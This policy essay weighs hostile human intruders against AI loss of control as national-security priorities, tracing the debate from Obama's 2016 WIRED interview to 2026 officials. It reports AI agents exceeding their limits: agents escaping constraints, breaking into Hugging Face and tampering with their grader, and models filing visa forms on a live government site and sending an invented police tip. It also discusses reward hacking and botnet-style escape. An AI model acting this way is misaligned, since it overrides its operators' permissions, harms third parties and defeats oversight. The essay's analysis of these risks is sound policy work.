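# Hostile actors and AI systems: the national-security case for putting intrusion ahead of machine takeover

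## The 2016 directive and the terms of the dispute

Governments that use artificial intelligence (AI), or whose adversaries use it, have to decide which of its dangers to guard against first. Some officials and researchers put hostile people first, including spies, criminals and armed groups who use AI to break into computer systems or who attack AI systems themselves. Others worry more about the AI itself. They argue that a capable enough system might act against its operators' intentions in ways the operators could not readily stop or reverse, which the field calls loss of control. A third group treats both dangers as one computer security problem.

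In an October 2016 interview with the technology magazine WIRED, President Barack Obama ranked hostile people above machine takeover as a concern. The remark came from a conversation rather than a policy paper, but it states the ranking compactly, and much of the later disagreement is about what he said or left out.

### The exchange in WIRED

Obama guest-edited WIRED's November 2016 issue. According to MIT News' *President Obama discusses artificial intelligence with Media Lab Director Joi Ito*, he chose Ito, who then ran the MIT Media Lab, to discuss AI with him. Scott Dadich, WIRED's editor-in-chief, moderated, and the magazine published the discussion online on 12 October. Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI* reports that the three talked for over an hour in the Roosevelt Room of the White House, on subjects from self-driving cars to Star Trek. Security was a small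 part of the conversation.

Dadich raised a worry he attributed to the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, that AI might outpace people's ability to understand it. Obama began with what he called the more immediate concern, "specialized AI", meaning systems that do one job well. General AI would handle most of the mental work that a person can do. If a computer can play the board game Go, he reasoned, then an algorithm that maximises profits on the New York Stock Exchange is probably not far off, and whoever developed it first could bring down the market, or at least cast doubt on its integrity. He then imagined an algorithm whose only job was to penetrate the nuclear codes and work out how to launch some missiles. If it taught itself and was really effective, he said, "then you've got problems." The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that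 Bostrom directed, reproduced the answer at length.

He directed his national security team not to "worry as much yet about machines taking over the world" but to concentrate on how well "nonstate actors or hostile actors" could "penetrate systems". He said this was "not conceptually different" from much of the cybersecurity work already under way, but that the government would have to be better at it because the people who might deploy such systems were "going to be a lot better now."

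Ito generally agreed, but said a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years. He thought it would take "a dozen or two different breakthroughs", and that people could watch for them. Obama joked about keeping somebody close to the power cord, ready to yank it out of the wall.

The conversation turned serious when Dadich asked about an arms race. Obama said that international norms and ways of verifying them were in their infancy, and that the line between offence and defence was blurred. He named Russia, China and Iran as the most sophisticated state actors, which helps explain his slightly odd pairing of "nonstate" and "hostile" actors. The two categories overlap, since a hostile actor is any person, group or state that means harm to the defender, and a nonstate actor is one that acts for no government. He presumably meant criminals and terrorists by "nonstate" and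 unfriendly governments by "hostile".

### Reading the directive closely

American presidents sign formal documents called directives, but Obama seems to have used the word more loosely. In the printed interview he introduced the instruction with "I think". In WIRED's video, which Nextgov's *Obama Discusses His Artificial Intelligence Fears* transcribes, he called it "part of" his directive but did not say what the other parts were.

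The instruction is also provisional, since "as much" makes it a matter of degree and "yet" makes it a matter of time. Obama put machine takeover a good way off, as Inverse noted in its report on the interview, but he never told his staff that it was impossible or silly. The ranking therefore rests on a forecast, and Ito's ten-year period ends in October 2026.

Both men assumed there would be warning. Ito expected a series of breakthroughs that people could monitor. Obama, in his remark about the power cord, assumed that somebody would recognise the moment and could still switch the machine off. If either assumption fails, "yet" becomes a poor guide, because the time to start worrying might pass unnoticed. Obama named no sign that should make his team reverse the order, so an official who accepted the ranking in 2016 has no rule for when to drop it.

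His claim of continuity ("not conceptually different") implies that intruders with AI do what intruders have always done, only faster or with more skill. If so, the existing agencies can keep their methods and mainly need to raise their standard. That is plausible when an attacker uses AI as a tool. It is less obviously right when the defender runs AI as well, because some attacks on an AI model don't need a flaw in the ordinary software around it, so defenders have nothing to patch.

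Obama did not mention that second situation. He feared people who would "deploy these systems", meaning intruders who bring their own AI. Someone who breaks into a government's AI model, or quietly feeds it false information, is a different problem, because the AI belongs to the defender and the harm comes from the defender's reliance on it. One can stretch "penetrate systems" to cover this case, but nothing in the exchange suggests that Obama had it in mind.

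Obama's own examples do not fit the directive especially well either. A trading firm whose algorithm wrecks the stock market may only want profit and need not be hostile to anyone. The missile algorithm has a malicious person behind it, but it is frightening largely because the program teaches itself and pursues one goal with no regard for anything else, which is close to the worry Dadich had asked about. It looks as if Obama sorted the dangers by who starts them, though his examples are also about how the software behaves once started.

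Some people in defence shared the worry about machine takeover with philosophers and entrepreneurs. Eighteen months earlier, *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?* (Eshelman and Derrick, 2015) had urged readers of the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* to consider that goal-driven, adaptive agents might become "an adversary instead of a tool". Obama was taking a side in an argument that people in defence had already begun. His nuclear example also reflected an existing concern in the field. Around the same time, *Cyberattacks on Nuclear Power Plants*, a report by the NTI, a non-profit concerned with nuclear risks, said that the organisation had gathered policy and military advisers to examine cyber threats to nuclear command systems.

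### Three dangers that need separate names

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) provided a clearer vocabulary. According to MeriTalk, the department released guidelines on 29 April 2024 for the companies and public bodies that run critical infrastructure, which the federal government divides into 16 sectors such as energy and water. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had set the deadline. The guidelines sort the risks into attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation.

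One electricity company can illustrate all of them. In an attack that uses AI, an intruder has a language model write a convincing email in a supplier's name, which tricks an engineer into typing her password into a fake login page. In an attack on an AI system, someone alters the sensor readings that go into the company's fault-detection model, so that a failing transformer looks healthy. In a failure with no attacker, the company's demand model forecasts far too low during a cold spell unlike anything in its training data, and the operators have too little power ready.

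Under the department's definitions, as given by SecurityWeek, attacks using AI include physical attacks as well as computer break-ins, provided that AI helps to plan, enhance or scale them. Failures cover any deficiency in how people plan, structure, implement or run an AI tool. This second category is broad enough to include a bad demand forecast, which does harm until someone notices and corrects it, and arguably loss of control, where operators cannot readily correct the system. The "machines taking over" of 2016 would be an extreme case in the same category, so a count of "AI failures" that combined it with bad forecasts would be a poor measure of either.

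The agencies responsible for each sector submitted risk assessments in January 2024, and DHS built the guidelines on them. According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, these agencies consistently regarded AI as a way for adversaries to expand and enhance the methods they already used. That view is very close to Obama's "not conceptually different" from seven and a half years earlier. The agreement deserves some weight, but the same assessments describe sectors that used AI mostly for prediction, and mostly in functions that were already partly automated, though the agencies expected more complex uses later. People who ran such modest systems had little chance to see either a serious attack on an AI system or anything like loss of control.

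The DHS categories sort events by cause, which the victim of a break-in may not know. Suppose an AI system enters a company's network without being told to. The company finds stolen passwords and copied files, just as it would after an attack by a criminal with AI tools, but the system's developer sees a failure with no attacker. Such an event is also hard to prosecute. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2026, includes a section on crimes in which people use AI to access or damage computers without authorisation, but prosecuting such a crime requires a person to charge.

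### How an intrusion proceeds

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system, or use of it beyond what its owner permitted. It usually happens in a sequence of steps, so defenders can interrupt it at several points.

The intruder first needs a way in, such as the engineer's password from the example above or an unpatched flaw in a program that faces the internet. Security specialists use the term attack surface for all the points at which an attacker can reach or influence a system, and the simplest defence is to have fewer of them. A second proof of identity at login, such as a physical key, makes a stolen password much less useful.

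Breaking into one account rarely gives an intruder much access. The engineer's account may open only her email and some drawings, so the intruder next seeks the privileges of an administrator, who can install software, read other people's files and create accounts. Intruders gain these privileges by exploiting further flaws or by finding an administrator's password left in a file. Defenders counter this with least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the access its task requires.

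With greater access rights, the intruder moves from machine to machine, looking for one that holds something of value. The company can limit this movement by separating parts of its network, so that the office computers cannot reach the power plant's controls. Movement also leaves traces. If the company has set up an alarm for unusual logins, it should go off when an engineer's account logs in to the payroll server at three in the morning.

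The intruder then copies the data, alters or destroys it, or locks it and demands a ransom. Altered data can be worse than stolen data, because people keep acting on it. Each of these steps has traditionally taken skill and patience. Obama predicted that intruders would get "a lot better", which amounts to predicting that AI would supply some of both.

### Models, weights, prompts, agents and sandboxes

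The programs at issue are mostly AI models, and in recent years mostly language models. Engineers start with a very large set of adjustable numbers and run a training process that changes them little by little until the model's outputs fit a large body of examples, rather than writing out the model's behaviour rule by rule. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. For security purposes the weights are the model, because a thief can copy the file that contains them, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's limits on who may use it and for what.

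A prompt is the text given to a language model when someone uses it. It may contain the user's question, the developer's standing instructions, and documents or web pages for the model to work on. The model receives all of this as one run of text, and attackers can exploit the lack of a reliable separation between the instructions and the material.

On its own, a language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools and accounts. A program reads the model's output, carries out any command in it (such as searching a mailbox or running code), passes the result back to the model as text, and repeats this until the task is done. The damage an agent can do therefore depends heavily on the access people give it. An intruder who gains influence over an agent with administrator's rights skips the first two steps of an intrusion.

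Developers who want to test a model or agent before trusting it with real accounts run it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the program away from real systems. A sandbox is like the walls inside the electricity company's network, except that it is meant to keep a program in rather than keep intruders out. It can fail for the same ordinary reasons, such as a wrong setting or a flaw in the software that enforces it.

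### The agencies, and a change of official vocabulary

Responsibility for these dangers lies with several bodies.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign intelligence from electronic signals and protects the US government's most sensitive networks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure nationally.
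- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates computer crime and foreign spying inside the United States.
- The Director of National Intelligence oversees the US intelligence agencies as a group and advises the president on what they find.
- Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises British organisations on defence and helps them through serious incidents.
- Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

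Only the last of these works mainly on the models themselves. The others came to AI through computer security, and they often work jointly. NSA's AI Security Center and CISA, with foreign partners, published advice for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. CISA and NCSC had already issued guidelines for developers, developed with 21 other agencies and ministries, as Security Magazine's *DHS CISA release joint guidelines for secure AI system development* reported.

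In American documents from the autumn of 2026 onwards, "Super Intelligence" may mean any AI system. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump issued on 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Agencies need not alter older regulations or contracts, according to the text printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Until Congress acts, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, which Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises as any machine-based system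 that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people.

Bostrom had used "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for an intellect far beyond the human one, and Dadich had that prospect in mind when he asked his question in 2016. In a federal document, the term now applies equally to an electricity company's demand forecast. An American official who warns of "SI threats" may mean a machine that escapes human control, or only more convincing fraudulent emails.

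## The view that hostile people are the main danger

Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, mostly discusses super intelligence as a security problem in terms of the people who might misuse it. Since 4 October 2026 he has also led the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI. By then, OpenAI's agents had already escaped their constraints and broken into Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models. Even so, Clayton argues, much as Obama did ten years earlier, that rival states and other people with bad intentions will use AI to do more of what they already do, and that the government has to stay ahead of them.

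### The Annual Threat Assessment

Every year the US intelligence agencies give Congress a public report, the Annual Threat Assessment. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the last three editions. In 2024 the agencies wrote that AI was "moving into its industrial age" and worried about governments using it to develop chemical weapons, create fake content and watch their own citizens. In 2025 they were more concerned with Russia's use of AI against drones and China's plan to become the most influential AI power by 2030. According to this summary, the agencies thought in both years that the danger came from whoever held the technology.

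The 2026 edition, released on 18 March, has about a page on AI. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century", names China as the most capable competitor, and says AI has already influenced targeting in recent wars. Two sentences concern the machines themselves. In one, the agencies say it is essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". In the other, they say that military and intelligence uses carry risks, and that careful engineering has to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before broad deployment. They do not explain what might go wrong or how likely they think it is.

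They write about human adversaries in much more detail. They expect China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups (gangs that lock a victim's files and demand payment) to keep attacking American networks, because the attacks bring in intelligence and money. The pages on cyber threats never mention AI. The only link between the two subjects is a clause in the AI passage about AI's potential to "influence offensive and defensive cyber operations".

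When Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee, she said that AI will probably accelerate the cyber threats from these states and criminals (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Her example was an operation in August 2025 in which intruders used an AI tool to extort governments, health services and religious institutions. She also said that humans must stay in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people", which is a stronger statement than any in the AI passage of the written report. The officials who put hostile people first therefore do not dismiss the danger of machine takeover, though they say very little about it.

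Commentators have read more into the assessment than it contains. Defense One's headline calls AI a "top global threat", but neither AI nor cyberattack is on the agencies' list of top concerns for the American homeland, which consists of organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, major power competition and weapons of mass destruction. Defense One also says Gabbard described the 2025 extortion as "China-run", but she does not do so in either published version of her statement. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, credit the agencies with treating AI as a force multiplier for adversaries. That is a reasonable guess at what the agencies believe, but the written passage barely says it. The agencies also never write that hostile people matter more than uncontrolled machines, so readers have to infer that ranking from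 how much detail each danger gets.

### Clayton's case in October 2026

Clayton is more explicit, telling the *Wall Street Journal* on 3 October that "the risk of not being first is high" because falling behind would increase the dangers, "particularly from our adversaries". He is a Wall Street lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in technology, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

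He expanded on this in a CNBC interview on 16 October, the day after the Force first met. Asianet Newsable reported him as saying that many of the worries about advanced AI come down to cybersecurity and digital infrastructure, where AI "amplifies" existing risks. He named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as states with real technical ability and said, "We need to stay ahead of them." *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him adding that the government was "focused on hardening those systems".

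"Amplifies" is a substantive claim, much the same as Obama's "not conceptually different". Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had made the same argument at a conference in September. According to CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*, he said that AI "hasn't created a new set of problems" and had instead exposed weaknesses that people had neglected for decades. He was speaking about AI that finds software flaws and writes code, where the claim is easiest to defend, and not about agents that act on their own.

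On 17 October, Clayton told developers whose AI breaks into government or private websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," and said Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). He had already rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and argued that consumer-protection and product-liability law can deal with AI harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

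If the law treats a break-in by an autonomous agent as the developer's act, the authorities again have a person or company to pursue and need no separate theory of machines that misbehave. That would fit autonomous agents into the older view that the main danger comes from people, though much depends on whether this legal approach works.

### The premises, tested

None of these officials sets the argument out in steps. Assembled from what they say, it seems to need five premises:

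1. Hostile actors intend harm and have a record of causing it.
2. They adapt to whatever the defender does.
3. Security agencies have the authority and the tools to stop them.
4. Work against intruders pays off whatever AI turns into.
5. When an AI system does harm, somebody is responsible and the authorities can find out who.

Gabbard told the Senate that North Korea probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. In March 2026, a hacking group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company. Hostile actors also use AI. In Pentagon testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Sutton (2026) cited a Google report that attackers were using its Gemini model at every stage of their operations. Frudd describes an Anthropic report that the Iranian government had used the company's models to track and target US Navy ships.

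Hostile actors' record of harm is good evidence that they are dangerous now, but it cannot show that something without a record is safe, particularly something new. By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had also begun to acquire a record of their own. Much of the harm done by people has no stated connection with AI. North Korea's thefts are a good reason to worry about North Korea, but a weaker reason to think that North Koreans with AI are a greater danger than AI nobody controls.

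The evidence on adaptation is better. The U.S. Intelligence Community describes North Koreans who get hired as IT staff under false identities, and warns that this inside access threatens even well-defended targets. Under pressure from counterterrorism operations and border controls, Al-Qaeda and ISIS have turned to online recruitment of people already in the United States. Adaptation distinguishes an opponent from an accident. A weakness in a company's defenses may never cause an accidental fault, but an intruder will keep searching until he finds it.

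AI agents fall somewhere between faulty equipment and human opponents. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, a model that could not use a practice version of a government form found the real website and submitted the form there. It got round an obstacle, which a faulty transformer never does. Adaptation is therefore no longer limited to people, although this model was nothing like an opponent who studies a target for months.

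The third premise makes two claims, and the one about authority is much stronger. In October 2026 the Justice Department set up its own AI task force to protect against misuse by foreign states, international criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Agencies know how to handle such people. That month the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a company conference room. Clayton said the case showed how far people would go to "supplant our leadership", though he did not claim a state was behind it. Agencies can end that kind of threat with an arrest, but they have no equivalent measure for a model.

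But the tools may be inadequate. In a letter to Clayton that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published on 17 November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Michael Rounds wrote that "our defenses are not keeping pace". They noted that organisations can need weeks or months to test and install a fix, while AI helps attackers exploit the flaw sooner. And although an agency that is equipped to deal with a danger has good reason to work on it, that does not show that the danger is the biggest one.

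The fourth premise seems to me the strongest of the five as a reason for action. In October, for example, AI tools found serious, decades-old flaws in PHP, a programming language used by millions of websites, and governments and companies took sites offline for repairs. Each repair helps keep out criminals, foreign spies and stray AI agents alike. Jason Bilnoski of the FBI made much the same point at Cairncross's conference when he said the answer to AI's difficulties was basic security hygiene.

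The premise covers only the hardening half of Clayton's programme. The other half, building more capable models to stay ahead of China, helps only if their operators can control them, which is in dispute. Also, work that helps against both dangers gives no reason to rank them. An official could accept the premise, fix the websites, and remain undecided about whether people or machines are the greater danger.

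The fifth premise is the weakest. Developers came forward in the cases Clayton was discussing, so nobody had to trace anything. In early October Anthropic told the State Department that its models had submitted 20 visa applications on a live government website during tests. PJ Media, citing a department official, dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, while MeriTalk, citing the *New York Times*, dates them all between May and August 2026. Either way, the department learned of the applications well after they were submitted, and from the company responsible.

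When no developer comes forward, it may be hard to trace who is responsible. Cantwell and Rounds report that American banks have found unauthorised AI agents in customer accounts, and sometimes cannot tell whether an agent is working for the customer or is a "rogue actor". They also mention a test in which researchers at the AI company Cohere reported that Qwen, a Chinese model, tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation. The senators concede that this does not establish malice. Even if it did, American product-liability law might not easily reach the developer. Clayton himself warned on CNBC that anyone can use open-source models for "nefarious" purposes after release. The developer and the operator of such a model are different people, so "your product" no longer identifies a single culprit.

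### What critics can say, and what the officials can answer

Agencies that exist to find spies and criminals may focus on hostile people because finding them is their job. All the wrongdoers in the Justice Department's memorandum are states, organisations or individuals. When Attorney General Todd Blanche announced the task force, he promised that AI would not be "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", as quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That promise does not obviously cover a system that goes wrong with no bad actor behind it.

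Policy also shapes what agencies report. Gabbard told the senators that the 2026 assessment followed the order of priorities in the president's National Security Strategy. Defense One points out that AI-generated disinformation took up much of the 2024 hearing but barely came up in 2026, after an administration opposed to work against disinformation had closed a key State Department office and pressed social-media companies to stop moderating content. The timing does not prove that policy caused the change. But if a type of threat can fade from view while allied governments still warn about it, the assessment's two sentences on human control are poor evidence that loss of control is a small danger. OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* defends the document as balanced, and warns that an assessment too closely aligned with policy looks "tailored to justify rather than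 to inform". Gabbard's remark concerned the order of topics, not the findings, so the assessment could follow the president's priorities and still be balanced.

A decent reply to this objection comes from Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. MI5 has worked against human adversaries for more than a century, and in October 2025 McCallum still put them first. He reported a 35 per cent rise in the number of people under investigation for state threats, according to The Algemeiner's *UK Facing Growing Threat From Russia, Iran, and Terrorists, MI5 Chief Says* (2025). He also said that terrorists were using AI for propaganda and to scout targets, and that states were using it to improve their cyberattacks, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. But he also raised the possibility of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said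 he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios, but that it would be "reckless" to ignore the possibility, and The Independent (2025) reported that British spies had begun work on it. McCallum ranks the two dangers in the same order as Obama but, unlike Obama, did not treat the lower ranking of autonomous AI as a reason to wait.

Obama's word "yet" implied that the order could change, but he never said what should make his staff reverse it. Ten years later, neither Clayton nor the assessment has said either. The assessment deals with threats "primarily during the next year", so it tends to give less weight to dangers expected later, although the agencies do make room for cases where early attention might prevent something worse. Its defenders could answer that each annual report is a review, and that the agencies can change the ranking every March. This is a fair answer if the danger grows slowly.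 It is less convincing if AI abilities can change a great deal within a year, and the reviewers would still need to know what to look for.

Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, came closer to naming a sign. In a speech in Doha on 5 December 2026, she warned at length about hostile states and rogue actors. But she also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, "imminent", and said mechanisms must be in place so that capabilities do not "surge beyond our ability to oversee or control them", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. An official who shares that forecast has little reason to treat loss of control as a distant problem.

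A usable condition would have to be observable by an agency and written down in advance. It might be a level of damage, such as a year in which undirected agents cost their victims as much as a major ransomware group does. Or it might be a single case in which the operators noticed what an agent was doing and could not stop it. Counting damage would catch a gradual build-up. The second test is closer to what Obama had in mind with his power cord, and it could be met before agents had done much damage.

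Clayton's rule about responsibility has a different weakness: it works before and after an incident but not during one. On 18 July 2026, during a test, one of Anthropic's models sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia website, whose spam filter kept it from the detectives. PJ Media reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The company was responsible throughout, but for ten weeks it did not know about the tip. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Michael Duffy, the government's acting chief information security officer, told a conference in August that "we likely won't have time to pick up the pieces". He was arguing against reacting to break-ins after they happen, which is largely how liability works.

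Clayton could reply that a company that expects to pay will install better controls beforehand. Liability usually works this way, and he does not rely on it alone, since he also wants to harden the systems an agent might enter. But deterrence requires a penalty and a fair chance of detection. The Force declared on 9 October that notifying victims and repairing the harm was "not optional", but PJ Media observes that it named no penalty for a company that stays silent. Deterrence also works best on conduct a company can foresee. A developer surprised by its own model can resolve to be more careful in general, which helps somewhat, but it cannot specifically forbid an act that nobody anticipated.

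The instruction to stay ahead may itself create danger. Clayton defends it by saying that other countries will build the technology whatever America does, and Cairncross added that a country that falls behind finds it much harder to catch up. Both points are plausible, but the U.S. Intelligence Community's own chapter on space describes how this kind of reasoning can go wrong. The agencies write that making American satellites safer and more capable will pose a "security dilemma" for competitors, meaning that one side's precautions look like a threat to the other. This will probably push competitors towards new weapons and more aggressive strategies. The agencies do not apply this to AI, but the mechanism does not depend on satellites. A government that fears an American lead might test its own models less before using them, or try harder to steal American ones. Clayton came close to conceding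 the risk of theft when he said that the bugging case showed what people would do to overtake the United States "or at least stay close to us".

Some of the risk may not depend on which country is ahead. Gabbard says in her prepared remarks, published as ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), that adopting AI at scale poses risks even if China overtakes the United States. Clayton prefers to compare AI with aviation, where the government promoted both the industry and its safety. The comparison is good, but regulators can ground a type of aircraft after a crash, and Clayton has ruled out the nearest equivalent for advanced models.

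Metreweli suggested that Britain and China could cooperate rather than race. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Pose 'Catastrophic Risks' to Global Security, MI6 Chief Warns* (2026), she proposed emergency hotlines, incident reporting and cooperation on safety testing of models, though she accepted that Beijing was itself a security worry for Britain. An official can support these measures and still think that hostile states are the main danger, because governments that trust each other have much less need of a hotline.

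## The view that the systems themselves are the main danger

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, once held a view of the timing much like Obama's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world and had little capacity for deception or cyberattack. He compares trying to make those models safe to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By the time he published the essay, he had decided that waiting no longer made sense.

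He gives two reasons. He says AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. The break-in at Hugging Face also alarmed him, because OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of more capable agents with equally bad aims could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. The damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

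Amodei does not estimate how likely this is. The fear is more modest than "machines taking over the world". A botnet on that scale would be somewhat like a vast crime wave with no person behind it, and most of it would be familiar to a security agency.

People who hold this view seldom rank the two dangers explicitly. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a January essay in which Amodei discusses AI that might "go rogue and overpower humanity" before he discusses people who misuse it, though that order is weak evidence of which he considers worse. In September he listed loss of control beside cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption without saying which was worst. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, used stronger language in a Guardian interview, *'Ultimate risk'* (Booth, 2025). He said humanity will have to decide by 2030 whether to take the "ultimate risk" of letting AI systems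 train themselves to become more powerful. Daily Sabah reports that in early December 2026 he warned against letting them improve themselves without human oversight, because nobody can be sure how safe increasingly powerful models are.

These texts best support the position that loss of control deserves at least as high a priority as intrusion, because an agency that starts work on it late may not get another chance.

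### From fast progress to a loss nobody can undo

The argument begins with how fast AI is improving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez reports its best guess in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*: by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

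Outsiders cannot check that 80 per cent, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version. The doubling also applies only to tasks that are easy to measure. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball mentions sceptics who think Anthropic's fast-growing spending on computing better explains its progress. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause of the speed-up, but readers cannot settle the question without the missing evidence.

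People at Anthropic expect the trend to go much further. Michael Sellitto, who leads its Asia-Pacific policy work, said on 3 December that Claude led almost none of the work of building a new model at the start of 2026 and 26 per cent of it by August. Without intervention, he said, models might train the next generation with no human oversight "as early as next year", according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder, gave a more cautious forecast in May, putting the chance that a model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

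Both forecasts are about whether AI can build AI. An official could accept either and still expect people to remain in control of the resulting systems, so the argument also needs a reason to think a capable system might pursue something its operators did not want.

A good score in training does not show why a model produced the outputs that earned it. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for repairing software faults, as counted by an automatic grader. An agent that has learned to repair faults will score well, but so will one that has learned to raise the count by whatever means work. The developer cannot tell them apart as long as repairing faults is the easiest way to raise the count. The difference appears only when the second agent finds a way to tamper with the grader, perhaps long after the developer has come to trust the agent. Amodei notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident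 tried to hack the grader evaluating them. One incident does not show how common such aims are, but it shows that a leading developer's training had failed to rule them out.

Alignment is the work of making a system's aims match its operators' intentions. Self-improvement could make alignment harder. Anthropic warned in a paper, summarised in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Flags Risks Of Humans Losing Control Over AI Systems*, that small faults in today's models might compound over successive generations and become harder to detect. Rodriguez adds that each new model arrives sooner than the last, so people have less time to check it before it starts helping to build the next.

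OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have a separate worry that does not depend on a system having the wrong aims. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, they argued in an essay of 30 November 2026 that even a system designed to follow instructions could become hard to control once people no longer understand its decisions. Such a system would presumably stop when told to, but people might not know when to tell it.

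A wrong aim matters most in an agent that can break into networks, because it can obtain access that nobody gave it. Least privilege limits the access operators give an agent, but not the access it gains by exploiting other people's weak passwords. Obama's idea of pulling the power cord has a similar problem. An agent running on a botnet would be spread across many people's computers, and each owner would have to notice the intruder and remove it.

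On this view, the danger differs from ordinary computer crime because some losses are permanent. After a typical break-in, the victim restores its files, the software's maker fixes the flaw, and other organisations install the fix. Defenders have learned much of what they know this way. But they can learn from an incident only if they are still in charge afterwards, and they might not be if an AI system kept control of the computers needed to remove it.

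The claim that recovery would become impossible is the least supported part of the argument. Nobody has seen this happen, and Amodei himself describes a persistent botnet, not a permanent one. He claims that the possible damage would keep growing as models became more capable, which is plausible but falls well short of showing that it would become irreversible.

If such a loss is possible and the safeguards take years to build, an agency cannot wait for proof. Using a car as an analogy, Clark told CNN that he had "a gas pedal" but no brake, and that people might want a brake at some point, as Isidore reports in *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself* (2026). He thought rivals could agree to build one, since Cold War governments had managed to stabilise parts of the nuclear arms race. In Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), Rachel Steratore,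 a senior researcher at RAND, also says that now is the time to prepare.

Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would also use the time for testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. An official could find this persuasive without thinking a takeover likely. Anthropic says in its June 2026 paper, *When AI builds itself*, that full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come before most institutions are ready.

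### What an expected-loss calculation can settle

People who rank loss of control highly often reason about expected loss, which is the chance of an event multiplied by the harm it would cause. The numbers in this example are invented, and the units of loss are arbitrary.

| Danger (invented numbers) | Chance in any year | Size of the loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious hostile intrusion | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
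| Loss of control | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Loss of control, at a tenth of that chance | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 |

If the annual chance of loss of control is 0.1 per cent, its expected harm is twice that of hostile intrusion, even though a typical decade has about five intrusions and no loss of control. An agency that ranks dangers by counting past incidents can therefore get the order wrong. If the chance is 0.01 per cent, hostile intrusion has five times the expected harm. The two are equal at 0.05 per cent, or one chance in 2,000 each year.

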